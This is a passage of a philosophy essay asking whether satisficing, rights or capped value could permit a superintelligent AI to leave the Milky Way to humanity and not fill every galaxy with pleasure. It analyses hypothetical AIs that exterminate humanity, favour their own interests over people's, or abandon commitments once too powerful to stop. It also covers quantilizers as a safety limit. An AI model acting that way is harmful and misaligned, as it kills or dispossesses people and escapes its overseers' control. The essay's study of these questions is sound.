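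A single galaxy full of pleasure would contain vastly more of it than the Earth ever has, so any fixed level that made sense for human affairs would be far below that amount. The AI would reach the level with its first galaxy and could leave the other 99,999,999,999 unused. Raising the level until the AI had to fill all but one galaxy would force everyone else to maximize, because the fixed-level test requires an agent who can't reach the level to do the best she can.

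A fraction has a similar problem, because no single fraction both gives people real relief and keeps an AI close to the best outcome. One third gives people a good deal of freedom but also lets the AI waste 33 billion galaxies. One part in 10^11 is just enough for the reserve, but it would let the health official, whose options range from 0 to 100 cures, fall short by only a billionth of a cure.

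The result for the fraction also depends heavily on the assumption that the worst option is worth 0. An AI that could fill the universe with pleasure could presumably also fill it with pain. If that outcome were worth −10^11, the gap between the best and worst options would double, and a fraction of one third would permit the AI to leave two thirds of the galaxies unused.

A fixed distance permits the reserve only if it is at least as large as the value of a galaxy. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) supposes, for illustration, that the Milky Way could support 10^24 thriving beings if people kept it and 10^45 even happier ones if the AI optimized it. On those figures, the distance would have to be about 10^45 happy lives. The distance of 30 lives that seemed generous for the health official is far too small, and one large enough to permit the reserve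 would also permit every crime in human history.

Permissions based on burdens to the agent don't allow the AI to choose less than the best outcome. If it feels no reluctance, choosing the best option takes no willpower, so it falls within any limit Chappell might set on the willpower morality can demand. If all its options are equally burdensome, Weber requires it to choose the best. On Hurka and Shubert's view, if the AI loses nothing, multiplying its loss by ten still gives zero. The AI would use up energy and computing power, but these matter only for the good they could do elsewhere, which the values of the outcomes already include.

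### The dilemma

Bands that ignore the sacrifice needed to do better allow the reserve, but they don't ensure that anyone lives in it. Suppose the AI fills every other galaxy, kills everyone on Earth and leaves the Milky Way empty. On Haggstrom's figures, an inhabited Milky Way has only about one part in 10^21 of the value it could have, so an empty one is scarcely worse. To permit the inhabited reserve and forbid the empty one, the cut-off would have to fall within that tiny gap. Almost any band that permits the inhabited reserve would therefore also let the AI exterminate humanity and leave the galaxy unused, which is another case of the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

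A defender of Bostrom's target could reply that the AI would never let people die for nothing, because it picks the permissible act that people would ideally prefer. That is probably true, but the AI must first find out which acts are permissible. If Bradley is right that permitting gratuitous prevention shows a theory to be false, a superintelligence would presumably see this too and look for a better theory. The most promising repairs make the permission to fall short of the best outcome depend on what the agent would lose by producing it.

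So the satisficer faces a dilemma. If the permitted band doesn't depend on what the agent would have to sacrifice to do better, it also lets the agent gratuitously prevent good. If the band requires such a sacrifice, an agent with nothing to sacrifice is never permitted to do less than the best.

Moral uncertainty weakens the case for the reserve. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that some band permits it to keep the galaxy in reserve and a 10% chance that maximizing is correct. A satisficing band never forbids the best outcome, so filling the Milky Way is permissible on both theories, while keeping it in reserve is permissible on only one. An AI that wanted to be as sure as possible of acting permissibly would fill it, even though it thought keeping it was probably permissible. Bostrom notes that an agent shouldn't always follow the theory she thinks most likely to be true, and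 that the severity of a possible wrong also counts, which in this case is the loss of a galaxy's worth of value.

### Counting what people would lose

Although people would lose everything, their losses can't justify the permission in place of the AI's own, because impartial value already includes them. Eight billion deaths count heavily against filling the Milky Way, but on the assumptions above the new pleasure outweighs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that complaints about demandingness concern only the burden on the person who has the duty. Counting the burdens on everyone affected would lead to something like impartial consequentialism. If the AI has nothing to lose, it is in the position of the passer-by who must save two strangers rather than one.

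The AI might have a special relationship with the people who made it and rely on it, as a nurse has with her patients, and permissions to avoid personal loss often extend to losses suffered by those close to the agent. But the AI would have to give people's good an immense weight. Haggstrom's figures are 10^24 beings and 10^45, a ratio of 10^21, while the weights Hurka mentions are around ten, or perhaps thirty when the agent's own life is at stake. A weight of 10^21 would permit a mother to choose a second of comfort for her child over the lives of everyone else on Earth.

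A better reply starts from Hurka's suggestion that nobody ever has to accept certain losses, such as being tortured to death. If being killed to make room for hedonium is another such loss, the ratio doesn't matter. But this permission belongs to the people who would die, and it doesn't obviously let an AI refuse the sacrifice on their behalf.

Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that people can transfer such permissions by "vesting" them in a proxy, who may then do what would otherwise be wrong for her. If you and two strangers were drowning, your proxy could save you instead of them. A natural objection is that such a permission gives a reason only to the person whose good is at stake. If Bazargan-Forward is right, people could make the AI their proxy, and the cost-based band would no longer be empty. But a proxy can hardly receive a stronger permission than people have to give, and one of ordinary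 weight would be far too weak against a ratio of 10^21. Each person can also vest only her own permission, and nearly all the inhabitants of the reserved galaxy would be born long after the AI made its choice, so they could not have appointed it. At most, the AI would hold the permissions of the eight billion people now alive to protect themselves and those close to them, and a few planets would be enough for that.

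### Value that levels off

All these figures assume that twice as many galaxies contain twice as much value. Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* asks whether the range of nearly ideal futures is wide or narrow, and the answer depends partly on this assumption. The essay calls a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close in value to the best. A view can be easygoing by setting an upper limit on value.

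Suppose value can never exceed 100, and each galaxy closes half the remaining distance to that limit. One galaxy is then worth 50, two are worth 75, and seven are worth more than 99. If the permitted band extends a fixed distance of 1 below the best outcome, the AI could stop after seven galaxies and lose almost none of the value, even though almost all the universe would be unused. If value stopped growing altogether at some point, even maximizing act-consequentialism would let the AI stop there, because all the remaining options would tie. The safety of the reserve would then depend little, if at all, on satisficing.

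If value levels off as more galaxies are filled, that would also answer an objection of Haggstrom's. Bostrom defends the reserve by saying that the AI could still achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms". Haggstrom replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder on the ground that more than seven billion other people are still alive. His reply is powerful if the value of each galaxy adds to the total, but if value levels off, the other galaxies are relevant because the more of them are full, the less the Milky Way adds.

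But the same reasoning then applies to the murder. If the universe already contained seven galaxies of happy people, adding or ending one happy life would barely change the total value. This is a strange result, because a happy person's life doesn't seem to become less important when happy people exist somewhere else.

Pain is a further difficulty. As Hurka argues, a limit that suits contentment doesn't suit pain, so we might let the value of pleasure level off while suffering keeps its full weight. The reserve would then be hard to justify, because free people and wild animals are bound to suffer sometimes. With the other galaxies full, their happiness would add almost no value while their suffering still counted in full, so the AI could improve the outcome by getting rid of them. Haggstrom describes an extreme case in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible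 universe would then be one without sentient beings, so a hedonistic AI would try to exterminate them all.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka's claim about contentment limits duty rather than value, and it concerns existing people. If the AI's only duty were to make existing people content, it could do so on Earth and leave every other galaxy empty, since there might be nobody there to be discontented. But Hurka sets no such limit for knowledge and achievement. An AI that cared about discoveries and great music might still have reason to fill the Milky Way with better scientists and composers than we are.

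Forethought also considers the less reassuring possibility that the value of a future might be the product of many separate factors, so that doing badly on any one of them loses most of what was possible. With ten equally important factors, a future would have to reach about 96% on each to come within a third of the best possible value. If it reached 90% on each, it would have only about 35% of the best possible value and would fall outside a band of one third. On this view, the AI could lose far more by getting one moral question wrong than by leaving one galaxy to people.

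### Rights in place of bands

Most people would say that the AI may not kill everyone. Their reason would be that people have a right not to be killed, not that enough pleasure already exists elsewhere.

W. D. Ross defended a theory with duties of this sort in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people have duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and that they must do as much good as they can whenever they can respect these duties. An AI that followed Ross would have no permitted band, but it would still have a duty not to kill us. Hurka and Shubert's view gives much the same result for an agent that loses nothing by doing good, because it adds constraints to the duty to promote the good.

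It is less clear that rights protect a whole galaxy. People have rights over their bodies, and perhaps collectively over the Earth, but they don't obviously own stars that nobody has visited. One argument for agent-relative permissions, which the Encyclopedia attributes to Fiona Woollard, is that our bodies, time and resources would not truly be ours if we had to give them up whenever others would benefit slightly more. This supports letting people keep what they already have, but not reserving for them everything they might one day reach. An AI could respect the argument by leaving us the solar system and filling the rest of the Milky Way. We would survive, but without most of the future that Bostrom wanted the reserve to protect.

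The right not to be killed may also give way when enough is at stake. At Hurka's illustrative rate of 100 lives saved for each person killed, killing eight billion people would require saving at least 800 billion. On Haggstrom's figures, filling the Milky Way would create 10^45 happy beings, which would easily meet this threshold if creating a happy being counted the same as saving one. There is good reason to deny that it does, since a person whom the AI fails to save loses something, while nobody is worse off because a happy being was never created. But anyone who gives this reply must give new beings essentially no weight, because with numbers this large even a tiny weight for each would be enough to meet the threshold.

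Bostrom's "satisficing" ethics goes further than Ross's by dropping the duty to do as much good as possible. As long as the AI respected a few basic constraints, it could keep the Milky Way for people and leave the other hundred billion galaxies empty. This is the clearest case of a moral theory that lets an AI leave enormous value unrealized, though it isn't a form of satisficing consequentialism. Unless the constraints included a duty to help, the AI would also be allowed to let a child drown whom it could effortlessly save. Under the moral permissibility target, it would probably save her anyway, because people would ideally want it to.

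Constraints also handle moral uncertainty better than permissions do. A permission to keep the galaxy doesn't make it wrong to fill it, so an AI that was unsure would fill it to be safe. But a right not to be killed would make it wrong to kill everyone in order to fill the galaxy. If the AI thought there was a 90% chance that people had this right and a 10% chance that maximizing was correct, each option would be wrong on one of the theories, so killing everyone would no longer be the safe choice.

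### An AI with something to lose

A future AI might have a good of its own. If it could be happy or miserable, it could bear costs, and the cost-based band would no longer be empty.

But the permission would protect the AI's interests rather than ours. If the AI's own good had ten times the normal weight, it could keep any galaxy worth at least a tenth as much to it as to the beings it could create there. If every galaxy were worth exactly a tenth as much to it, it could keep them all, and 90% of the achievable value would go unrealized. A permission meant to protect ordinary people from excessive demands would then let an extremely powerful AI do almost nothing for anyone else.

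The stakes would be higher still if the AI were a "super-beneficiary", which *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The paper points out that such minds could make the world impartially more valuable while making common moral norms much more demanding for everyone else. Impartial value alone might favour giving such an AI a large share of the universe. Extra weight for its own good would then let it keep even more, and the permission would still not require it to leave a galaxy for us.

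Pummer's permission based on autonomy doesn't depend on welfare, so it might allow an AI with its own projects to decline to spend billions of years making hedonium, much as a cellist may decline to become a doctor. But if this permission has limited weight, the value at stake in a hundred billion galaxies would surely outweigh it. And people would benefit only if the AI's preferred project left them alone.

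The builders might be able to design an AI that would be miserable if the Milky Way disappeared, so that giving it up would be a serious sacrifice for the AI. But they could equally design one that would love to fill it. It would be odd if the preferences they installed were all that determined whether letting humanity survive was permissible or wrong. The more important question is whether the builders are permitted to choose a goal that preserves the galaxy.

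### The builders' choice

Unlike the AI, the builders have a personal stake, because they and their families will die if the goal they give it ends in hedonium. They therefore have agent-relative permissions, and can act on them without a proxy. But the ratio of lives forgone to lives saved also counts against them. If a woman may not save her own life by letting a hundred strangers die, it is hard to see how she may save it by leaving 10^45 possible lives uncreated, unless failing to create those lives is less serious than letting strangers die.

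Haggstrom imagines Bostrom doing the last piece of programming and choosing between a universe entirely of hedonium and one with the Milky Way set apart as a reserve. He argues that if hedonistic consequentialism is true, choosing the reserve would be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth, so nobody could call that choice consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and doesn't know what he would do.

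The objection is convincing in that case, where the builder is certain to succeed whichever goal he chooses, but real builders would not be certain. Bostrom observes that the morally best proposal may demand so much that it has no chance of being carried out, and that promoting one that is nearly as good could then be morally better. On the assumptions used above, the reserve gives up one part in 10^11 of the total value, so it has the higher expected value if it makes success more likely by even slightly more than one part in 10^11. It surely would, since most people would do everything they could to stop a project that planned to kill them.

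This argument uses the same fraction that Haggstrom rejects, but here it is relevant. If the project fails, none of the other galaxies will contain hedonium, so the builders' choice affects all of them. Even a maximizer could then be *required* to choose the reserve, because it is the builders' best option, so no permission to do less than the best is needed.

However, this argument applies only until the AI is too powerful for anyone to stop. After that, keeping the reserve would no longer increase its chance of success, and an AI free to reconsider would have no reason of this kind to leave people their galaxy. The builders would have to give it a goal it could not abandon then, or one that included keeping promises, which would reintroduce constraints.

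In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft paper written ten years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2024) warned against the opposite mistake. He suggested that it may be objectionable to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, and compared this to the selfishness of someone who pursues only his own interest. Keeping one galaxy in a hundred billion is hardly selfish in this way, since it is like keeping a ten-thousandth of a cent out of $100,000. But Bostrom's comparison does count against building an AI that gives people whatever they want and ignores everyone else, and any band that lets the AI stop at one galaxy would allow it to do that.

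Builders may also want an AI to stop short of the best outcome for safety reasons, which are separate from whether morality permits it to. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks a range of acts considered fairly safe, such as those a person might perform, by how well they achieve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 1%. It is then at most 100 times as likely to perform any particular act as it would be if it picked from the whole range, which limits the risk of it achieving its goal in a bizarre and harmful way. Aspiration-based agents aim for a set amount of something instead of as much as possible, which leaves them free to choose a safer way of getting it. Designers propose such limits because they fear that the stated goal is mistaken or that extreme ways of achieving it are dangerous. If they knew that the goal was right and the AI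 would pursue it safely, this reason would disappear, but a satisficing consequentialist would still say that the AI may stop at good enough. A maximizing consequentialist could consistently build a quantilizer, because limiting the AI may be the safest way to get the best result.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks its models to use good judgment while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).
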